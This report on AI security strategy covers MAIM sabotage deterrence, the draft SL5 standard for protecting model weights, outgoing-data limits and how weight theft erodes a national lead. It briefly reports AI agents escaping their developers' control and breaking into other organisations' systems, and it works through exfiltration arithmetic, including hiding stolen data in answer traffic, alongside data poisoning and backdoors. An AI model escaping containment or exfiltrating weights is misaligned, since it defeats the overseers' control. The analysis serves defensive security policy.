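Suppose an attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it spends on the attack. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 12 times that spending to justify attacking, but if the chance is 10%, it has to be worth 910 times. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking much less attractive, because they lower its chance of success.

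The same model assumes that whoever wins the AI race and keeps control of the result is safe from retaliation. Under MAIM, a rival therefore has to act before the project succeeds.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, it may be impossible to tell who carried out a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur. They are right that prevention doesn't require everything that retaliation does, but rivals must still be able to see the project, disable it in time, and convince its owner that they would do so.

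### Whether rivals can see the project

A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold agrees that states should track chips and data centres but doubts that this would show how close a rival is to superintelligence. Progress also depends on better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

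He also warns that progress could come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and that spies would have to watch many companies, some with several sites. At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models. Governments would also hide their progress and spread false information about it.

A state that fails to detect a rival's project may end up at the rival's mercy, while a state that wrongly thinks it has detected one may start a war. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion, and that spies raise the alarm 90% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't. An alarm would then be correct only about a third of the time. Arnold fears that each side would expect the other to attack on weak evidence and would therefore want to attack first.

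Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these fears, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce them. That answers the charge that MAIM causes the problem, but sabotage based on bad information would be just as dangerous. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.

Whether rivals can detect a dangerous project also depends on how AI develops. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states could probably detect a project that needed a large pre-training run, but might get no warning if a little post-training on an existing model were enough. Post-training already accounts for a growing share of improvements, so watching for large training runs may become less reliable.

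### Whether they can disable it in time

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They say states must be able to detect and stop a forbidden project in less than its "breakout time", the time it needs to advance secretly beyond what rivals will tolerate. If spies take two months to notice, leaders one month to decide and saboteurs one month to act, the response takes four months. That is fast enough to stop a recursion lasting a year, but not one lasting six weeks, which would be over before the spies noticed it.

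In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis questions whether rivals could both detect any stage of progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say he allows for a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, of days or weeks, whereas most projections are for months or years. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has observed such a recursion. Abecassis's colleagues Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty.

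Saboteurs also have to do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner could rebuild its data centres, move the training run or spread it across many sites. The strikes of 2026 showed how fragile data centres are, but a single strike would probably delay a leading developer by only weeks or months. Delaney counts China's sabotage as effective only if it delays American AI by at least six months, which would probably require attacks on several sites or repeated attacks on the same ones. Repeated attacks may get harder as defenders learn from each one, and Barnett and Scher worry that the attackers could run out of methods.

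AI 2027 raises a further difficulty for MAIM, which depends on sabotage working for the side that is behind. In Romeo Dean's forecast for the scenario, sabotage is most useful to the side that is already ahead, and Chinese attacks never slow the American leader by more than 5%.

Deterrence would also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotage can delay progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently, because algorithms and chips will keep improving. If better algorithms continue to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a training run that needs 64,000 chips today will need 1,000 in four years and be much easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this limit. They want MAIM to last for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint.

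Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic objection. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well keep going. Suppose racing costs *c*, success is worth *V*, and sabotage works with probability *q*. Racing is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*V* > *c*. If success is worth 100 times the cost, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 99% of the time.

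Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful, because the racer would have to spend money on protection and might choose less provocative methods. Delaney gives the better answer that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for American restraint. The United States would then gain something by stopping, which the calculation above leaves out.

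### Whether anyone would believe the threat

In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China would risk nuclear war even by hacking an American AI project, and more so by firing a missile at one. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American leaders expect that, they may treat the threat of sabotage as a bluff, especially since China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action.

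It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would obviously justify a war. Most governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and would see a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja name the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line, though Delaney considers even that fuzzy. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, and that uncertainty makes Russia more careful. A state could begin with minor sabotage and escalate if the rival ignored the warning. Attitudes to attacking data centres could also change, as attitudes to nuclear strategy did after 1945.

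Gradual escalation makes the threat more believable, partly because events might get out of hand. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls that the economist Thomas Schelling pictured nuclear rivals as two people holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can put pressure on the other by making an accident more likely. Cyberattacks on AI projects could work in the same way, and would also risk getting out of hand.

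Countries that lag in AI could also pose a danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Such a country would have little AI of its own to lose if its rivals sabotaged it in return.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its power, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result would be 39% if each figure were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly the odds fall when three uncertain things must all be true.

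Even a stable standoff would leave the risk that an AI escapes human control. Barnett and Scher note that the United States and China might still rush recklessly towards superintelligence for economic reasons, even if each credibly promised not to seek dominance over the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states might train AI to overpower their enemies, which could encourage it to seek power in general, although a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

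### Safe from thieves, open to rivals

MAIM conflicts with the usual advice on protecting AI models. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not pursue SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, because it would hide projects from rivals and make cyberattacks less effective. Barnett and Scher write that MAIM requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project.

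On RAND's scale, this would be roughly SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not intelligence agencies. Security may be hard to keep at that level, because as AI agents make hacking easier for amateurs and criminals, developers will need stronger security to keep them out, and that will also hinder states.

Some of the access that would let Chinese spies check on a training run could also let them copy the model's weights. One reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted stealing weights as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. A leader that accepted MAIM might therefore have to accept losing much of its lead to theft. The thief could also use the stolen model to start a dangerous project of its own.

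Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learn to stop hackers and covert saboteurs, rivals may be able to threaten them only with missiles. A state might then fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a superintelligence there, risking nuclear war. They don't reject deterrence for this reason, since racing also increases the risk of nuclear war and they can't say which would be worse.

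Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative in which the United States protects its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. Their alternative resembles a proposal that applied nuclear deterrence to AI before *Superintelligence Strategy* did. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could help rival AI powers coexist.

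A government that tried to combine the two policies could end up with the disadvantages of both. If it brought its AI companies to SL5 but left their data centres above ground, it would block the mildest forms of sabotage but not the most dangerous one.

Inspections could ease the conflict by showing rivals how a developer uses its chips without giving them access to the weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept such checks only if the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. But inspections alone wouldn't let a rival stop a project. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like, and nobody seems to have a good answer.

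### Proposed deals and official reactions

The idea of using force to limit AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) proposed a milder threat. President Trump could enforce a deal with China by threatening cyberattacks on data centres that broke it, and trackers on AI chips would help to find those data centres. The United States makes the threats in this plan, and China would be unlikely to accept that unless it could also act against American violations.

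Proposals from 2026 rely more on talks and incentives. China Books Review's *Before parity* warns that China will have more reason to sabotage American AI the further behind it feels. It suggests letting selected Chinese companies use Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in their software, with Anthropic's engineers running the tests, in exchange for Chinese restraint. This could make sabotage less tempting, though it would also give Chinese companies some benefit from a model that Anthropic has kept from most customers.

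In September the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the two governments set up an emergency line and define what "genuine security threat" from frontier AI would lead them to slow down. That definition could serve as the kind of red line Hendrycks and Khoja want, without a threat of sabotage backing it.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the planned dialogue between the two countries to stay a modest exchange of technical practices. NIPP (2026), another American think tank, doubts that China would keep an agreement, arguing that it has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. If NIPP is right, an AI agreement would need some means of enforcement, and threatening sabotage is one of the few that wouldn't depend on China's cooperation.

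Neither government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Five days later, Trump answered a question about slowing AI down with "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The piece contrasted his remark with Schmidt's warning that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage.

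These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the threat of sabotage already restrains states. Supporters of MAIM could answer that their main red line is fully automated AI research, which no company has announced. But the threat can prevent a race only if it influences governments while they are still deciding how fast to build, and there is little public sign that it does.

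## The proposal for data centres that a leading state could not rob

Deterrence by sabotage works only while rivals can reach the leader's data centres. The opposite proposal is to build data centres that even the most capable states could not steal from. RAND calls this security level 5 (SL5) and considered it out of reach in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the project's first draft of the rules, with advice from security staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

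### What an SL5 site would look like

Under the draft, a company would train its models on a network with no connection to the outside world, and its researchers would use them there too. The network could link several buildings, but each would have to meet much the same rules as the rooms where American officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. Staff would enter through double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Shielding would keep radio signals from leaking out. Data sent between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the data.

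The weights would stay in even more isolated areas, called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there.

The company would sort its staff into five tiers and investigate the upper tiers most thoroughly. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. Two people would have to approve any critical operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for this. Ordinary background checks cover criminal records and past jobs, while investigators for a government clearance also look into debts and foreign contacts, and lying to them can be a crime. But Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, called American clearances too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign researchers they could not replace.

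Ordinary encryption leaves weights exposed while a model is running. At SL5 the chip would decrypt them and encrypt anything it sent out, so a thief who controlled the server or tapped the cables between chips would get nothing readable. Chips now on sale can't fully do this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of the protection, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

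*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda for the whole field, proposes a more radical design. Its "secure weight module" is a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. The module would have no operating system or drivers for a hacker to exploit. It would still take in questions and return answers, so even a perfect one would not prevent distillation. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resistant to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away.

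Outside data is harder to handle because the company needs it. New data would wait in a separate area for automatic screening and human review. Nobody can read trillions of words, so the reviewers could check only a sample and might easily miss 250 poisoned documents. Thiergart and colleagues admit that screening can't yet reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

### What it would cost in money, time and research

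In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposed a national programme to reach SL5. It would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't pre-train them. The government would then build full-scale data centres with private partners.

| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | Time for a company to reach SL3 | About one year |
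| Gekker and colleagues | Time to reach SL4 | Two to three years |
| Gekker and colleagues | Time to reach SL5, with government support | At least five years |
| Thiergart and colleagues | When SL5 could be available | 2028 or 2029, with six months to activate it |
| Nevo | Cost of full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Gekker and colleagues | Slowdown from a secure weight module | Under 10%, as a design goal |

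The two dates for SL5 are hard to reconcile. Five years from the start of the task force would be March 2030, and a project that started in July 2026 would take until 2031. The later dates seem more realistic because chip makers need years to add security features. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says the SL5 team is still building mock data centres with AI companies.

None of these estimates comes with a published calculation, and they aren't independent, because Nevo also co-wrote the July agenda and Gekker contributed to the task force's draft. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions appears to cover whole data centres, including chips that a developer might have bought anyway, so the extra cost of the security could be much lower.

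No one in this group estimates how much research would slow down. Thiergart says only that the extreme compartments typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. The rule that the company must test and sign all code in a weight enclave would also slow people down. If a researcher makes five changes a day and each approval takes an hour, the approvals take five hours. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce the burden by letting AI systems run their experiments outside the enclaves.

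Nevo and the task force therefore want companies to be able to adopt SL5 quickly, without working under it yet. Companies would prepare the parts that take years, such as buildings and chips, but accept the inconvenience of working under SL5 only once a model was important enough. Nevo suggests that a model found to be critical after its training could also be moved to the pilot sites. This would save a great deal of research time, but it would work only if the company recognised the danger early and nobody had copied the model before the move. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 is ready.

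### How a limit on outgoing data works

A company can make weights slow to steal by limiting how fast any data can leave. A file of *S* bytes takes at least *S*/*b* seconds to pass through a connection that carries *b* bytes a second. Taking out 10 terabytes (10^13 bytes) in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) therefore requires only about 1.3 megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

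To make the theft take longer than that, the company has to keep all outgoing data, including legitimate traffic, below 1.3 megabytes a second. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit at the edge of each weight enclave, so that it would still work if an attacker controlled every computer inside.

A site that serves customers can't operate under such a limit. A token of text takes about four bytes, so an answer that appears at 50 tokens a second uses 200 bytes a second. The limit would allow about 6,400 such answers at once. A million at once would use 200 megabytes a second, and a thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need 58 days to take the 10 terabytes. Images and video would require far more capacity.

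The company could check whether the outgoing data looks like normal answers, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. Most developers serve customers from several sites. If ten sites hold the same model, a thief inside all of them could take a tenth of the file from each, and a limit on outgoing data that should make the theft take 90 days would make it take only nine.

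In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models at SL5 at all. The task force's isolated network is for training and internal use, and RAND did not require full isolation for copies that serve customers. A company could therefore protect a new model very well until its release, but less well afterwards. For now, developers need the sales, but Thiergart and colleagues think the weaker protection will matter less once AI does most AI research, because a model will then be worth more inside the company than on sale.

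Smaller files weaken the limit even at a site with no customers. The times below assume a limit of 1.3 megabytes a second.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A very large model | 10 terabytes | 90 days |
| A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 18 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per weight | 0.5 terabytes | Four and a half days |
| Answers for distillation, as many tokens as in the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 | 26 gigabytes | Under six hours |
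| The text of the documents Linwei Ding copied from Google | 42 megabytes | About half a minute |

Compression reduces a model's quality somewhat, but a thief may accept this. To make the compressed model take 90 days to steal, the company would have to lower the limit to about 64 kilobytes a second, enough for some 320 answers at once. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size, but that advantage shrinks as compression improves.

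The limit also makes it harder to spread the work over several sites, which is the best protection against missiles. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself. Under the limit, sending one update for a model with a trillion weights would take 18 days. Larger transfers would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that reinforcement learning might manage with one such delivery a day, but they concede that training across sites may be infeasible.

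### Where the companies stand

AI companies say little about how well they protect their weights. Thiergart's impression in May 2025, from working with the companies, was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while others were much further behind, and she said some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues still wrote that AI companies could reach SL3 within about a year, which suggests that many had not yet done so. Most are therefore probably between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps one or two ahead.

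The companies' published commitments in 2025 were no more ambitious. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI committed to no specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

All three leading American developers have backed confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, that Anthropic has co-published a design for running models confidentially, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies the technique for its highest-risk models. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon is working on it with Anthropic. These steps are useful, but they mostly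 cover models that serve customers, and training exposes equally valuable data.

In the summer of 2026 AI agents escaped their developers' control and broke into other organisations' systems. This danger came from inside the companies, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that many of the measures that keep spies out would also help to contain an AI. If an agent can get out of a network, a state could probably get data out of it too.

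The main public response was a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed at the White House in late September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026), it is 308 words long and has the companies follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The administration has not explained how this should work. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the agreement "no substitute for hard law". He also said that new model generations now arrive weeks apart, which gives security staff little time to prepare for each one.

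AI models are making attacks easier. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes a test in which a model took more than 246 separate actions to break into a simulation of the network of Equifax, a credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model about seven months older. Because RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, a company that changes nothing may drop a level as those attackers get better tools.

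### Why a company may spend too little

A company has good reasons to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but it would bear only part of the loss if the model were stolen. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor to use in a future war. The backdoor would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to search for it.

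Suppose a security measure costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by *d*. A theft would cost the company *L* and the rest of the country *E*. The company gains from the measure if *dL* > *C*, but the country as a whole gains if *d*(*L* + *E*) > *C*.

For example, suppose the protection costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $30 billion, the company saves an average of $0.75 billion a year and won't buy the protection. The country would save $5.25 billion. The government could make the protection worth buying for the company by paying at least $1.25 billion of the cost, and the public would still benefit. The figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *E*.

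Competition makes the problem worse, because money and time spent on security can't go into the next model. If two companies have equally good models and only one pays for SL5, that company falls behind, and the country gains very little because a thief can steal the other company's model.

Demand from customers partly corrects this. Banks and government agencies want proof that an AI company's staff can't read their data, and Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware that provides this proof also protects the model's weights. They expect AI companies to compete on offering such proof. But no ordinary customer will pay more because a company has investigated its researchers' debts or shielded its buildings against eavesdropping.

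### Government help

Companies cannot meet some parts of SL5 on their own. According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully imitate an attack by a leading state. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the passwords of real insiders. Companies would then have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found. The Cipher Brief's article recommends faster warnings about foreign operations and a lead agency for the industry's security.

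Nevo proposes that the government own the SL5 data centres and that public-private partnerships run them, as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. This would settle who pays, and several companies could share a site. It would also give the government physical control of the machines that hold the companies' most valuable models, which some companies may not want. Thiergart suggests smaller rewards for companies that reach a given security level, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These would cost the public less and leave the companies in charge, but they are unlikely to cover the whole cost of SL5.

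The top-ranked measure in the July agenda was instead a declared American policy on how the government would respond to the theft or sabotage of AI. Such a policy would need no new technology, but it would have to deal with attackers who deny responsibility, and naming certain data centres as vital would show rivals which ones to target. More than 20 experts contributed to the agenda, 14 of them in the workshop that refined and scored the options, so the ranking reflects a small group's opinion.

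### Standards and audits

A government can't easily pay for or require SL5 until someone defines it in terms that an inspector can check. IAPS, a think tank, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. This is beginning to change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, held a workshop in July 2026. Its agenda included the task force's SL5 rules, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's AI testing centre (NIST, 2026).

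By early August NIST had also released its own draft on the security of AI data centres, the law firm Wiley reports in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft proposes basic measures, which are a starting point for ordinary good practice but fall far short of SL5.

A standard also needs honest testing. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may learn to pass an audit without becoming safer. They cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Resident inspectors at an AI company could see how it works on an ordinary day, which an annual visit can't show. They would need the same vetting as the staff, because they would have access too. The agenda's case for audits warrants a little caution, since three of its twelve writers work for Irregular, which sells audits. They disclose this interest, and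 RAND had outside reviewers check for bias.

### What the law requires

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argues that companies' voluntary promises go only as far as the companies allow. Binding requirements would deal with the problem of competition, because a careful company's rivals would have to pay for safety as well. However, the letter covers AI safety in general and contains no specific request to protect model weights.

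Congress had not agreed on such a law by early October. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a bill associated with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar appeared far from a deal, and that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was another possible route to a law. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and punishing illicit extraction of American models' capabilities. Most of that extraction is distillation, which SL5 would not prevent at a company that keeps selling access to its models.

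Gekker and colleagues cite a narrower option, section 1627 of the annual defence bill for 2026, which proposes physical and cybersecurity rules that AI companies would have to meet to win Pentagon contracts. The rules would cover insiders and suppliers as well as computer systems. The proposal does not specify how the government would enforce them or protect the trade secrets it learned.

A contract rule is probably easier to pass than a general law, and the Pentagon could help pay for the security through the price of the contract. But a company could avoid the rule by turning down the work, or might try to meet it only at sites that handle military projects. To protect a national lead, the rule would have to cover the place where the company trains its best model, whoever the customer is.

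## What the cases imply for the value of a lead and of security

Four of the nine cases concern real or alleged attacks on AI developers or data centres in the past few years. Another covers two historical operations against nuclear programmes. The rest are an expert study, a scenario and two proposals.

| Case | Target | Attacker | How the victim found out | Months gained or lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
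| RAND's study | Model weights | Anyone from amateurs to states | No attack took place | No estimate | Judgements of 32 experts |
| Google | Chip and supercomputer documents | Linwei Ding, an employee | It learned of his company in China | No gain shown | Strong for the theft, none for a gain |
| Distillation | Answers from American models | Six Chinese developers, allegedly | Patterns in accounts and traffic | Unknown | Allegations based on private logs |
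| ByteDance | Training runs for research | Tian Keyu, an intern | A colleague came across altered code | Almost three lost, by one anonymous account | ByteDance confirmed some interference |
| Data centres | Cloud sites and supercomputers | Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine | Immediately | No measured delay to frontier AI | Strong for the damage, weak for the delay |
| Nuclear programmes | American bomb design; Iranian centrifuges | Soviet spies; reportedly the United States and Israel | Years later in both cases | 12 to 24 gained; up to 3 lost | Good records, disputed estimates |
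| AI 2027 | Weights of Agent-2 | China | An AI monitor noticed, too late | Gap falls from six months to two | Fiction |
| Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) | A rival's superintelligence project | Rival states | No attack took place | At least six lost, for one researcher to call it effective | Argument only |
| Level 5 security (SL5) | Model weights | The most capable states | No attack took place | No estimate | An untested draft standard |

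The most precise figures come from the scenario. The Soviet bomb is the only real case with a usable estimate of the time a theft saved. The evidence of theft is strongest in Ding's case, but nobody has measured a gain from it, although he told a Chinese government talent programme that he would help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026).

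Distillation may have saved Chinese developers more time than any other method. In November the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, partly with the help of American firms that supply training data. If so, the gap of four to eight months in 2026 would have been larger without copying.

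### How a risk of theft reduces a lead

A simple calculation shows how much of a lead a leader should expect to keep. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published estimate. Let *L* be the lead in months, *p* the chance that a rival steals the leader's best model, and *f* the gap that remains after a theft. The expected lead is

(1 − *p*)*L* + *pf*

Some gap remains because the leader keeps working while the thief gets the model running. The table assumes a gap of one month.

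| Lead without theft | Chance of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 20% | 5 months |
| 9 months | 50% | 5 months |

Reducing the chance of theft from 50% to 20% is therefore worth as much to this leader as three extra months of lead. But security also slows research. With a 20% chance of theft, a lead of 4.1 months gives the same expected lead, 3.5 months, as a six-month lead with a 50% chance of theft. The protection is worth having if it delays the leader by less than about 1.9 months. If it made research 10% slower, the delay would reach that limit in about 19 months. This supports the SL5 task force's plan to prepare early but delay the most burdensome measures.

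Nobody knows the true value of *p*, though most of the people polled at the 2024 workshop that informed AI 2027 expected a state to steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Recent break-ins have reached material close to what such a thief would want. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, said hackers had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. They reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which cites Bloomberg. There is no sign that these included a frontier model. The newsletter *AI #192*, by thezvi, reports that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software. Staff discuss their work there, so a spy would find know-how rather than weights.

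Sabotage makes the loss worse. Suppose an attack halts the leader for four months, while the rival, working at half the leader's usual pace, makes as much progress as the leader normally would in two. Without a theft, the lead falls from six months to four. After a theft, it falls from one month to minus one, and the leader catches up two months after it resumes work. Either attack alone would leave the leader ahead in this example.

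The result depends heavily on the rival's speed. AI 2027 assumes that China works at roughly half the leader's pace in mid-2027. If the rival instead worked as fast as the leader, the same halt would cut the lead to two months if nothing had been stolen. If the rival had stolen the model, the leader would end up three months behind and stay there unless it sped up. Followers have kept the gap fairly stable in recent years, so their usual pace is probably closer to the leader's than to half of it, although they would slow down somewhat with no leader to follow.

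A rival can also steal more than once. A 20% chance of theft each year adds up to a 49% chance of at least one theft over three years. If a rival working at half the leader's pace succeeded every year, the lead would grow from one month to seven between thefts and average four. If the rival succeeded every six months, the lead would average two and a half months. A company that wants to preserve its lead therefore needs to find out how a theft happened, or the next one will work the same way.

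In the calculation so far, each side's speed doesn't depend on its model. Suppose instead that research speed doubles with every six months' worth of progress. A leader six months ahead then works twice as fast as its rival. If both speeds stayed fixed for half a year, the lead would grow to 12 months' worth of progress. If a theft left the rival only one month behind, the rival would work at 89% of the leader's speed, and the lead would grow to only about 2.3 months over the same period. The theft would then have reduced the lead by nearly ten months, up from five at the time of the theft. These figures apply only if the thief has enough chips to use the model as fully as its owner does.

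### What limits the worth of a stolen model

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, warned AI companies in September 2026 that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. He asked five of them for data on all known theft attempts, Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. A theft could close most of the gap between the best models on each side, but the thief would still have to run the stolen model, improve it and eventually replace it.

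Running a stolen model may be the thief's largest expense. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers a future in which developers stop making training runs bigger and instead get better results by running models for longer on each question. He points out that a thief would then save only the cost of training, which is the smaller part, and would still have to pay to run the model.

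Ord gives a rough formula for when answering questions takes more computing than pre-training. Pre-training takes computing in proportion to *ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Answering questions takes *dNI*, where *d* is the number of questions and *I* the number of tokens per answer. For a model like GPT-4, Ord uses 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so answering takes more computing than pre-training after 10 billion questions. If answers become 100 times longer, that happens after 100 million questions.

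Ord's conclusion is less convincing for models that get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. He assumes that this training costs little compared with running the model, but developers now rely on it more. A thief who steals the weights gets the results of this training without paying for it.

A shortage of chips also matters less for some uses than for others. A thief with few chips would struggle to run the model for a whole economy, but it could use most of its computing on a few important problems. An intelligence service using a stolen model to find flaws in an enemy's software might need only a small share of the country's chips.

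The value of stolen weights also falls quickly. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $50 million to match a year later and $12.5 million after two years. Pilz and colleagues give an extreme example from image recognition, where training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

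A rival that already has a good model gains less from stealing another. Moonshot admits that its Kimi K3 trails the best American models, but claims it beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If that claim is true, stealing either model's weights would add little to Moonshot's abilities in that area, though it could help in others.

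Weights reveal little about how the developer made the model, and this missing know-how limits what a thief can do next. But Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that if a company trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief might still be able to get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A commenter on the post doubted that current models contain such information.

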